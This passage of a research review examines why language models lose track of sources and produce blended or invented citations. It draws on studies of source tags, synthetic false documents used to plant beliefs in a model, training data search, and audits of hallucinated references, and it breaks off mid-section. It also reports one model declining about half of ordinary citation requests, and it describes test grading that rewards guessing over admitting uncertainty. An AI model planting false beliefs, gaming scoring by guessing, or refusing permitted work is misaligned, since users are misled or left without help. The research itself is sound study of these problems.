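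The effect appeared in several other language models, in a small model trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in an image classifier. Among Pythia models, it first became noticeable at about one billion weights and grew with size. On the direct question about names, the model did better with statements carrying a third tag it had never seen than with those carrying the reliable tag, a result that remains unexplained. This makes it harder to describe the effect simply as trust in the reliable source, although the reliable tag did better when the researchers combined the two stages.

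One possible mechanism involves the gradients that training uses to change the weights. For each new statement and each question about the same string, Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the directions of the two gradients:

similarity = (g statement · g question) / (length of g statement × length of g question)

A similarity near 1 means that a training step on the statement also moves the weights in a direction that helps the model answer the question. After the first stage, the similarity was higher for statements with the reliable tag, even though the model hadn't yet trained on any of them. The researchers aren't sure what produces this alignment.

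They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify which tag had accompanied a string in training. The probe read the model's activity as it processed a question about that string. It failed when the training statements had the order tag, string, name, but succeeded when the order was string, tag, name. This fits the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". When the tag always comes first, the model is never trained to predict it from the string.

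In the standard version of the experiment, the source affected how well the model learned a statement, but the probe found no trace of the source when the model used that statement. This is only some evidence that the information is missing, because it could be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Still, the pattern is close to source amnesia, in which someone remembers a fact but not where they learned it.

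### Disclaimers on false documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used labels in plain English, which are more like the labels on real text than tags made of random letters are, but had much less effect. They studied how deeply a model comes to believe a false fact after training on documents that support it. For each fact, another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, averaging about 500 tokens. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then measured belief by whether the model's answers fitted the false version or the true one.

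In one set of experiments, every false document opened with a disclaimer. A short version stated that the document was synthetic and intended to make a language model believe something false. A longer version also identified the false claims. The disclaimers reduced the model's belief in what the researchers call egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but didn't always eliminate it. They made little or no difference to belief in subtle falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air, or in invented news, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. A more conspicuous label, calling the document a fake from "Makebelievistan", worked no better.

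The model could understand the disclaimers. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily picked out the warning and identified the documents as false. During training, it either didn't use this ability or used it and learned the claims anyway.

The training loss may explain this, though Slocum and colleagues did not test the explanation. A model can predict these documents well by learning that Roman concrete absorbs methane, or by learning that this claim appears after a disclaimer. Both lower the loss equally unless documents without disclaimers contradict the claim. The training data contains many statements of the true law of gravity, but probably very little about concrete and methane. This would also explain why the tags worked for Krasheninnikov and colleagues. Their tags helped the model predict answers elsewhere in the training data, but a disclaimer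 at the top of every false document did not help it predict anything else.

The apparent authority of a source also made no real difference to belief. Slocum and colleagues tested this by rewriting the documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody identifiable. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Stating the false fact clearly and consistently across documents strengthened belief most.

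One kind of label did work when the researchers trained the model on chats instead of documents. Each chat began with an instruction saying that certain facts were false and that the model must pretend they were true. When the researchers later removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers, even for plausible facts. They think training had changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. Adding the same instruction to documents lowered the model's belief in the false facts but didn't prevent it in every case.

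These results suggest that even if the novel in which a herb cures malaria were labelled as fiction in the training data, a model might still learn the cure as fact. The people in Marsh's experiments also learned false information from stories, although they knew while reading that these were stories, and a warning didn't prevent it.

### Teaching a model to name its documents

The source can survive training if developers make predicting it part of the task. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, wanted a model to cite the training document behind an answer without searching for it. (Other researchers have added web addresses to training text, but with the aim of improving what the model knows.)

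Researchers built 100,000 short documents from the biographies of invented people. Each document combined facts about at least two people, such as where Lora Johnston worked and what Isaiah Brown studied, and had an identifier made from the first three letters of their last names, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". The researchers trained TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion weights, further on these documents and their identifiers. They then used half of the documents to train it to answer questions and add the right identifier. They tested it on the other half, which it had seen with identifiers but had never practised citing.

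Placing the identifier once at the beginning or end of a document didn't teach the model to cite the untested half. The researchers suspect that this linked the identifier to the whole document, whereas a question concerns a single fact. Two methods worked. One repeated the identifier after every sentence. The other placed it at the end, but taught the model to follow its answer with the rest of the document before giving the identifier.

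With the repeated identifiers, the model answered 88.8% of the questions about the untested documents correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those answers. The identifiers included letters from people's names, which could have given it a hint, so Khalifa and colleagues also tried random eight-digit numbers. The model still picked the right document 39.8% of the time. Guessing among so many documents would almost never succeed, so the model had stored something about where individual facts came from. But the researchers restricted it to existing identifiers, so the experiment can't show whether it would otherwise have made some up.

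The model's ability to cite sources depended on data augmentation, which means training it on altered copies of its data. Khalifa and colleagues found that copying a fact into several different documents improved the model's answers but not its citations. Shuffling the sentences within a document, so that the same facts appeared with the same identifier in a new order, improved both. This result parallels the distinction between item detection and source discrimination. Repeating a fact across documents, as happens with most facts on the web, strengthens the model's memory of the fact, but only repeating it alongside the same identifier strengthens the link to its source.

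The researchers also had to keep neighbouring documents apart. To save computing time, developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence and let the model attend from one to the next. In early tests, this badly hurt citation because the model linked identifiers to facts from surrounding documents. A psychologist would call this a failure of binding, caused here by how the training program arranged the text.

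Repeating the source identifiers increased the number of training tokens by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Documents with more facts were harder for the model to cite. Khalifa and colleagues suggest applying the method only to sources that developers consider reliable, such as Wikipedia. The experiment shows that a language model can learn to cite its training documents, but because the data were artificial and the model was small, it doesn't show how well this would work on the web as a whole.

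### Is "failure" the right word?

A strong objection to applying any of this to ordinary models is that standard training never gives them a record of which document taught them a fact. Schacter's patients failed to remember sources that healthy people remembered easily, but a model without stored sources has nothing to monitor. The term "source amnesia" would therefore misdescribe a missing feature as a malfunction.

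Standard training can make use of information about a source. In the experiments with tags, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used the ordinary training objective with no special machinery for sources, and the model still learned more from statements with one tag than from statements with the other. It therefore seems fair to speak of a "failure" when training doesn't use this information. With the disclaimers, the model learned the false claim even though the label was in the text and the model could interpret it.

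The failure happens during training, however, not when the model answers. Someone who barely registers a friend's voice on the phone while answering an email also loses the source at the start, and psychologists count the resulting mistake as a source-monitoring error. But that person may still vaguely remember a phone call, whereas the probe in the standard version of the tag experiment found no comparable trace of the source. A model in that position may have no evidence to misjudge when a user asks where a fact came from.

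The objection mostly holds for individual documents. Ordinary training does little to make a model retain which of a thousand pages a fact came from, such as Canberra being the capital of Australia, and the fact doesn't depend on any one of them. Khalifa and colleagues showed that a model can learn which document a fact came from, so the gap isn't inevitable, but this took added identifiers, shuffled copies of the documents and extra training in citing them. The source-tracking account is better supported for kinds of source, such as fiction or reference, or reliable and unreliable sites, but that evidence comes from artificial facts and from extra training of existing models. Nobody has yet shown how far these results apply to the billions of varied documents in a model's original training.

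### Searching the training data instead

If the weights can't supply the document, someone with access to the training data can search for it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has made public. The tool compares an answer with the model's full training data, which for the largest OLMo model is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

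The tool looks for the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. An index that stores every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows makes this fast, in the way that a dictionary saves its user from reading every page. To skip stock phrases, the tool gives each stretch a score,

score = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token n)

where each p is the token's overall frequency in the training data. A low score means that a stretch is long, contains rare words, or both. The tool keeps the lowest-scoring stretches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how closely their words match the whole conversation. This takes about four and a half seconds for an answer of typical length.

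In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found the same words in training documents. A user could open one of these documents, follow the link to the original web page, and judge whether to trust it. In another example, the model solved a competition mathematics problem, and the tool found a line of its calculation word for word in the training data.

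The tool works only on the finished text, so it would return the same documents if a person had typed the answer. Because it uses no information from the weights, it can find a match even when the model contains no record of any source. A match therefore doesn't mean that the model could have named the document itself.

A match does not prove that the document caused the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as proof or as a citation that supports the answer. Hundreds of other pages may give the date of the World Fair in slightly different words, and the model may have learned more from them together than from the page with the exact match. A model that has learned arithmetic could also produce a line of calculation without having seen that line before. A search for exact matches would also miss a document from which the model learned a fact if the model then stated that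 fact in new words.

Proving that a document caused an answer would require knowing what the model would have written without it. The direct test is to retrain the model without the document, which takes far too much computation to do for each answer. *Influence functions* instead use gradients to estimate how much a training example affected an answer, but Liu and colleagues point out that they too require too much computation to be practical for trillions of tokens. And when a thousand pages state the same fact, removing any one of them would probably change nothing, so there may be no single document that the model ought to have cited.

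## References assembled from parts of real ones

The authors, title, journal and year in a reference all belong to one work, whereas a widely known fact may have no single source. When a language model gets some of these parts wrong, a reader can look up each one to see whether it belongs to another real work. If the parts come from several works, the model seems to have retained them but not the links between them. People make this kind of error too, and psychologists have measured when it happens.

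### When people recombine what they remember

Reinitz, Lammers and Cochran (1992), in *Memory-conjunction errors*, give the example of a man who meets a Mr. Gillcrest and a Mr. Rosemond and later calls one of them "Mr. Rosecrest". To study such errors, they had 48 students memorise 24 two-syllable nonsense words. After about 15 minutes on another task, the students looked at 18 words and circled the ones they had studied. Six were words they had studied, six were conjunction words, which joined the first syllable of one studied word to the second syllable of another, and six were feature words, which joined a studied syllable to a new one.

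The students circled 93% of the old words and 33% of the conjunction words, accepting conjunction words slightly more than three times as often as feature words. The researchers then warned another group that some words would recombine old syllables. That group accepted only 19% of the conjunction words, but it also recognised fewer of the old words (84%) and still accepted conjunction words about three times as often as feature words. The warning made people more cautious but no better at telling recombined words from old ones.

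Drawings of faces gave similar results. In the last experiment, students said they had seen 71% of the old faces, 52% of faces that combined features from two old ones, 19% of faces that were half old and half new, and 13% of entirely new faces. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically reliable. False recognition became common only when every part of the face was old.

Writing a reference is closer to recall than to recognition, so the most relevant experiment tested recall. Twenty-four students studied 18 sentences such as "The lawyer saw the bear" and wrote down as many as they could, getting 8.9 right on average. Thirteen students combined nouns from two different sentences at least once, making about 19 such errors in total. Only three errors combined a studied noun with one from outside the list.

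Reinitz and colleagues conclude that memory keeps the parts of an item somewhat independently, and that remembering involves reassembling them. If the parts survive but the links between them don't, a person can combine parts of different items. The researchers couldn't rule out another explanation, that recombined items feel more familiar because more of their parts are old. But this doesn't easily explain the recall errors, because there was no test item to feel familiar. Later experiments in *Study repetition and the rejection of conjunction lures* support an account with two processes, familiarity and recollection. People who had to answer quickly accepted more recombined words than people who had longer, presumably because they had less time to recollect the real ones.

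### What GPT-4.1 keeps of a reference

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) examined which parts of a reference a model can reproduce from its weights alone. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without web search, for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics. The model had to fill in separate fields for the authors, year, title, journal, volume, issue and pages, and leave a field empty if unsure. Niimi then looked for each paper on Google Scholar, mainly by its title, and recorded its citation count.

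Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. The number of citations served as a stand-in for how often a reference had appeared in the training data. For the papers that existed, Niimi converted the generated and true references into lists of numbers representing their meaning and calculated how similar the two lists were, with 1 meaning identical. The best-fitting line was

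similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

so a paper with ten times as many citations scored about 0.2 higher on average. Citations accounted for 56% of the variation in similarity.

Niimi also reports two thresholds. An S-shaped curve fitted to the same data reaches its midpoint at ln(citations) = 2.360 / 0.523, or about 90 citations, which Niimi takes as the point where the model begins to recall references instead of composing them. The second threshold is 1,248 citations, above which Niimi describes references as memorised almost word for word. That seems too strong, because 1,248 is just the lowest citation count among the near-perfect references. The line above predicts a similarity of only 0.76 there, and Niimi also prints faulty references to papers with 2,613, 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations.

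Among the 68 partly wrong references, titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as a paper's citation count rose, starting from fairly low counts. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi's explanation is that blogs and online discussions often mention a paper's title and first author, while the other details rarely appear outside reference lists. This fits what Khalifa and colleagues found with artificial documents, where repeating a fact strengthened its link to a source only if the source's identifier was repeated with it.

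However, the advantage for titles comes partly from the method. Niimi matched references mainly by title, so a reference with a badly garbled title would usually count as unmatched and drop out of this analysis.

The year had almost no correlation with citations (0.04). Niimi suggests that the model picks a year that is typical for the topic. A simpler explanation is the prompt, which asked for recent papers and included a sample entry dated 2023. All four faulty references that Niimi prints as representative errors are dated 2023, although the real papers came out between 2020 and 2022. GPT-4.1 may have copied the date from the sample or changed the dates of older papers to fit the request. In either case, the wrong year would be weak evidence of what the weights contain.

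The most-cited of these four papers is the best example of blending. GPT-4.1 credited Ian Goodfellow and colleagues with *Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives* in *Communications of the ACM*. Goodfellow's group published *Generative adversarial nets* at a conference in 2014 and *Generative adversarial networks* in that journal in 2020. Neither has the subtitle, which sounds like that of a survey. Niimi calls this memory interference and compares it to a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which similar stored patterns can merge into a false one. Niimi means this as an analogy, not as evidence of how GPT-4.1 works.

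### How a common association crowds out a rarer one

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* that models merge facts even when every training statement is true. They call the cause *knowledge overshadowing*. When a question contains several conditions, the model may answer as if it contained only the most common one. For example, when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered "Kim Jong Un".

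In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on pairs of artificial statements that shared most of their words but had different endings. A natural example would be "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". If the first is much more common, a model may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". The researchers measured

R = p(common ending | rare prompt) / p(common ending | common prompt)

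and varied P, the number of times the common statement appeared for each appearance of the rare one, from 2 to 100. The results followed

R = α · log(P / P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants, so each doubling of P added the same amount to the error rate. Errors also increased when the two prompts shared more of their words, and they were more common in larger models. The fitted law predicted error rates in models that the researchers had fine-tuned on other tasks, with an average relative error of 8%.

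They also asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, a paper by Yi Tay. The model answered "Kaplan", the author of a better-known paper on scaling laws. A single question can't show how often this happens, but the error fits the expected pattern, in which words shared by two titles lead the model to name the more famous author.

Does the rarer fact disappear from the weights, or does it just lose the competition? The researchers tested a correction that compares the model's predictions with and without the distinctive words in the prompt:

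score(y) = log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt without the distinctive words)

This lowers the score of any answer that the common words alone would suggest. On one overshadowing test, it raised the share of correct answers from 20.8% to 46.8% for a Llama 2 model and from 21.6% to 49.5% for a Mistral model. In at least those extra cases, the model had enough information to answer correctly but wasn't using it. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) traced overshadowing to competing pathways through models' attention heads, the units that carry out attention within each layer.

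If references work in the same way, a model could have stored who wrote a paper but still name someone more famous. That would be a retrieval failure, like forgetting who recommended a restaurant until something reminds you.

### Tracing a blended reference

Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, checked the references in 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They work for GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text. According to Fortune (2026), a member of the company's machine-learning team checked every reference that the software flagged. One came from a paper about recommender systems, and each of its parts has a real origin:

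| Field | In the reference | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Diederik P. Kingma and Jimmy Ba | *Adam*, their paper on a method for training neural networks |
| Title | *Deepfm: a factorization-machine based neural network for ctr prediction* | A 2017 paper by Huifeng Guo and colleagues on predicting which links people will click |
| Conference | International Conference on Learning Representations | *Adam* |
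| Year | 2015 | *Adam* |

As with "Mr. Rosecrest," every part of this reference is real and only the combination is false. Both papers are well known, and a paper on recommender systems could cite both. But GPTZero's audit can't show that a language model made the mistake. An author who copied the entry for *Adam* in a reference file and replaced only the title would have produced the same result.

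Niimi traces a messier reference that GPT-4.1 definitely wrote. The model was asked for papers on RFM analysis, which ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. It attributed *RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making* to Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora. Chitturi and Raghunathan did write a paper together, but it was about emotions and product preferences. "RFM and CLV" begins the title of a 2005 paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee, and the journal GPT-4.1 named is also real. Niimi describes the rest of the title and the numbers as fictitious. The reference also gives the wrong initials, with "P. Chitturi" and "B. Raghunathan" for Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan.

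### Broken links or likely guesses?

Two explanations could account for references like these. One is lost binding, in which the model knows several real works but has lost track of which parts go together. The other is independent sampling, in which the model fills each field with something common in the subject area, and some of the choices happen to be real. They make different predictions:

| | Lost binding | Independent sampling |
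|---|---|---|
| Can the model cite the original works correctly? | Usually, if asked about each one with enough cues | Not necessarily |
| Do parts of the same work stay together? | Often, where some links survive | Only by chance |
| Do blends contain invented parts? | Rarely, as in human recall | Often |
| Do two works exchange parts in both directions? | Often | Only by chance |

In its strict form, independent sampling fails. Suppose one in ten references in a field came from the conference in the *Adam* entry and one in ten was from 2015. If the model chose them independently, both would match Kingma and Ba's paper only 1% of the time. Similarly, Chitturi and Raghunathan are an unlikely pair to pick at random for a paper on customer data. This isn't surprising, because a language model predicts each token from everything before it:

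p(reference) = p(authors) × p(title | authors) × p(journal | authors, title) × …

After a model writes "Kingma and Ba", it becomes much more likely to write the conference and year of *Adam*. A sampled reference can therefore contain several details from the same real work even if the model never retrieved a complete record and took it apart.

Other references look much more like a collection of likely names. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) found a real 2023 paper on programming with an AI assistant credited to three other people. They could find no record of those three publishing together, and one name seemed to be a garbled version of a well-known researcher's. GPTZero's list includes a reference with no matching title that names Alec Radford and Noam Shazeer, two prominent AI researchers, as co-authors. GPTZero recorded no author match because it compares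 whole author lists, so its audit can treat a reference as having no real authors even when some of the names are real.

This matters because two studies disagree about whether models invent references or corrupt real ones. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, concludes that they invent them, having classed 66 of GPTZero's 100 references as total fabrications and only 27 as mixtures of real and false parts. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from references that its database search couldn't verify. It classed 58.3% as probably real, 31% as near misses, 4.7% as loosely inspired by real work and 6.0% as fabrications, based on their similarity to real titles. But the largest group may include real papers that the search missed, and a made-up title full of stock phrases will resemble some real title in a busy field. Neither study's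 figures show whether the model started from a particular paper.

A model could also copy a false reference from its training data, which would not be a source-tracking failure. Ansari suggests this happened with one reference that also appeared in an earlier preprint. However, GPTZero found that reference in a paper on a method called NFL-BA, and the preprint is also about NFL-BA. The preprint is probably an earlier draft of the same paper, so the authors may have kept their own bad reference.

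*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) has the best data on which fields of a reference go wrong together. Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for full references, with web search turned on. When the author field was wrong, the journal or conference was also wrong 77% of the time. They take this as a sign that the model had retrieved a different paper.

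Their own counts suggest this was rare. Of 1,372 faulty references, only 14 had three or more fields from another work, while 895 had one or two errors of any kind. Roughly 250 references had a wrong or missing author, so those 14 can't explain most of the clustering. Missing information is a more likely cause. Models left out 10.1% of the fields they should have filled, invented 1.8%, and took 1.0% from the wrong work. Some of the wrong journals were also closely related to the right ones, such as *Physical Review A* for *Physical Review Letters*, a mistake a model could make without confusing two particular papers. The test isn't ideal for studying blends, though, because the models could search and already had the title and first author.

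The direction of the errors is also a clue to their cause. *Evidence from multifeature whole-report in visual short-term memory* tested memory for coloured objects and found that only 43% to 63% of apparent swaps were true exchanges, depending on whether people reported colour or location first. It attributed the rest, which were one-sided, to guessing. In a true exchange of references, a model would credit *DeepFM* to Kingma and Ba and also credit *Adam* to Guo and colleagues. Overshadowing predicts mostly one-sided errors, with obscure papers credited to famous authors. The DeepSeek answer fits that prediction, as does the *DeepFM* reference if a model wrote it.

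Overall, the evidence favours a version of sampling in which each part of a reference influences the next and famous works have the most influence. When people in the sentence experiment wrote down a wrong pair of nouns, both nouns nearly always came from the studied list, whereas models often produce references that mix real parts with invented ones. Lost binding is more convincing for cases like Goodfellow's two papers, whose titles are nearly identical and whose references the model had probably seen many times. The source-tracking account fits those cases best, along with any in which the right author was in the weights but the model named a more famous one.

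A stronger test would copy Reinitz and colleagues' design. Researchers would first find papers that a model can cite correctly when asked about each one, then ask it for references on the same topics and count the blends. If the model had lost only the links, blends of two known papers should greatly outnumber blends of a known paper with something invented. None of these studies first checked which papers the model could cite correctly.

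## References to works that do not exist

A reader can trace the parts of a blended reference back to real works, but some references have titles that belong to no work, like the paper on detritivores that LLaMA-2 supplied. These are the hardest case for the source-tracking account, whose first premise is that the system holds content from some source. Since nobody wrote the detritivore paper, the error can't come from losing track of who wrote it.

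Most studies count a reference as invented when they can't find a work with that title. This wrongly includes some real papers whose titles were badly garbled and some that the databases lack. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) keeps a separate category for references whose existence nobody can reliably confirm or rule out. Many studies have no such category, so their rates of invented references are probably somewhat too high.

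### How often models invent references

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics. The papers contained 636 citations in total, and 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that don't exist.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, an audit from March 2026, covered 69,557 citations from ten small and mid-range models. It searched three databases for each citation and scored the best match out of 100, mostly on the title. If citations scoring below 80 are counted as invented, the rate of invention ranges from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With a cut-off of 65, the range is 9.3% to 23.8%, so near matches account for much of the difference between models.

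These overall rates probably understate how often the models invent references from memory, because some prompts supplied a list of real papers and asked the model to choose five. At the stricter cut-off, the audit reports rates of 55.0% for requests for "seminal" papers and 74.1% for recent ones. The overall rate of about 42% is lower than both, which is hard to explain unless it includes choices from the supplied lists.

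The audit also had a control condition, in which the prompt explicitly told the models not to cite anything. They produced no formal citations in 3,030 answers, which shows that they can follow this instruction. The audit concludes that requests for citations cause models to invent them, and that models have no intrinsic tendency to do so, but the control doesn't show what models would do if the prompt didn't mention citations.

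The audit's findings on agreement are more useful. Titles that only one model cited matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles that two models cited and 95.6% for three or more. When a prompt was repeated three times, citations that a model gave only once were real 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave at least twice. These figures may overstate the value of agreement if they include prompts that asked models to choose from the same list of real papers, since the models would naturally agree. Still, the pattern makes sense because several models can learn the same real title from their training data, while there are so many plausible false titles that two models will rarely invent the same one.

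Models also invent fewer references on familiar topics. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews on three mental disorders, and it invented 35 of the 176 references. The rate was 6% for major depression, which has a vast literature, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. For binge eating disorder, it was 17% in a general review and 46% in a review of digital treatments. Each of these figures comes from one or two reviews, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Of the 33 invented references with a digital object identifier, a permanent code for finding an article online, 21 had identifiers that led to real but unrelated articles.

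Newer models still invent references when they can't search. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked models to supply it. Across the 26 models, 55.4% of the responses named a paper the researchers couldn't find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

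Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it answered, it invented 21.3% of its references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented only 13.0% and hardly ever declined. Even among references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, only about half had the right authors. The usual mistake was to give the correct first author and make up the others.

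Fifty of the passages had originally been published with an invented reference. Topaz and colleagues found that the models rarely repeated it, as they might have if they had learned it from the published paper. When the models invented a reference, it was generally a different one. Copying false references from training data therefore doesn't seem to explain many of these errors.

Search helps but doesn't remove the problem. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten search-enabled systems. It counted an address as probably never having existed if the link failed and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Such addresses made up 3.0% to 13.3% of those cited, depending on the system.

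Deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. But there were only two such agents, and their rates differed widely (13.3% for Google's and 3.5% for OpenAI's). In a separate test, Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, which cut the share of failing links to below 1%. However, the article a link was supposed to lead to may exist elsewhere even if the address is invented.

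### Counting them in published papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many invented references authors fail to notice, which laboratory tests can't show. It uses 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

They searched for every title in large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some references had always failed such searches because of typing errors, formatting problems or gaps in the databases. The researchers therefore treated the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed only the excess to language models. In its simplest form, the estimate is

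invented references = unmatched references − (earlier unmatched rate × all references)

For example, suppose 1% of titles used to go unmatched, and 1.4% of a million new references now do. The estimate would be 14,000 − 10,000 = 4,000 invented references. The method doesn't identify which of the 14,000 are invented.

By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate a total of 146,932 for 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. They consider this conservative, partly because it excludes references that give a real title with the wrong authors.

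The method assumes that nothing else raised the rate of unmatched references. The timing supports this, since the rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more invented references, with a correlation of 0.44.

The names on references to nonexistent works were 22.2% less likely to match a real researcher than the names on real references. But the researchers who did match had published 68.8% more papers than those credited in comparable real references. The models seem to have combined made-up names with prominent ones, much as they do in blended references.

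### Why a model has to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary training would lead a model to state falsehoods even if every document in its training data were true. Their explanation of invented facts does not involve the model losing track of its sources.

The main example in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, all wrong. Three chatbots asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation also gave three different answers, none of them correct.

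The argument starts by comparing two tasks, producing true statements and recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible errors. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, set at 1 divided by the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

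error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (number of valid statements / number of plausible errors) − δ

Here δ measures poor calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur. Ordinary training tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

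For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, they derive a more specific bound. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- s is the share of training examples that give the answer to a question found nowhere else in the training data.
- m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays.
- N is the number of training examples.

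Suppose that s is 20%, that there are 100 million examples, and that the model is perfectly calibrated. The second term is then 2/364, or about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. The error rate must be at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, or 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term would be about 0.90, and the bound would be useless because it would be negative.

The bound applies even to a model that memorises every fact it has seen only once, because the number of such facts is used to estimate how many others never appeared. This idea goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating the chance that the next item in a sample will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, then roughly 20% of further questions of the same kind will be about people whose birthdays the model never saw. The forced errors are about those people, and they don't come from losing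 track of a source, because the model never had one for those birthdays.

The birthday theorem applies more directly to "Who wrote this obscure paper?" than to "Name five papers on this topic". A model could answer the second question with famous papers it has seen hundreds of times, but training rewards it for imitating real reference lists, which include plenty of obscure work. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) found signs of models running out of papers they could recall. The researchers asked nine open models for lists of 5, 10 or 15 references. Accuracy was highest for the first two references and fell sharply afterward. Even the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, got only 10.5% of references completely right in lists of five and 8.0% in lists of fifteen.

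### Why finished chatbots keep guessing

The bound applies to a model that has only learned to predict text. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucinations are not inevitable. They blame the tests that developers use to compare models. If a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model with a 30% chance of being right can expect 0.3 points from guessing and none from abstaining. To maximize its score, it should always guess. Of the ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

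They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a model with a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.5, a mistake loses one point, and the model with 30% confidence would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points by answering, so it does better to abstain.

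Kalai and colleagues base their argument about grading on how tests are scored, and they didn't train models under both scoring systems to compare them. But the amount of guessing isn't fixed, since Claude Opus 4.8 declined half the requests in a test where most models almost never declined.

Together, the statistical and grading arguments explain most of the audits' findings. Models invent more references on obscure and recent topics, where their training data contains fewer papers. The invented references also change from one run to the next, as they would if the model were guessing. Both patterns can occur without the model confusing one source with another.

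### When a familiar name switches off a refusal

To abstain at the right times, a model needs some internal indication of whether it can answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such an indication in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs, counting an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

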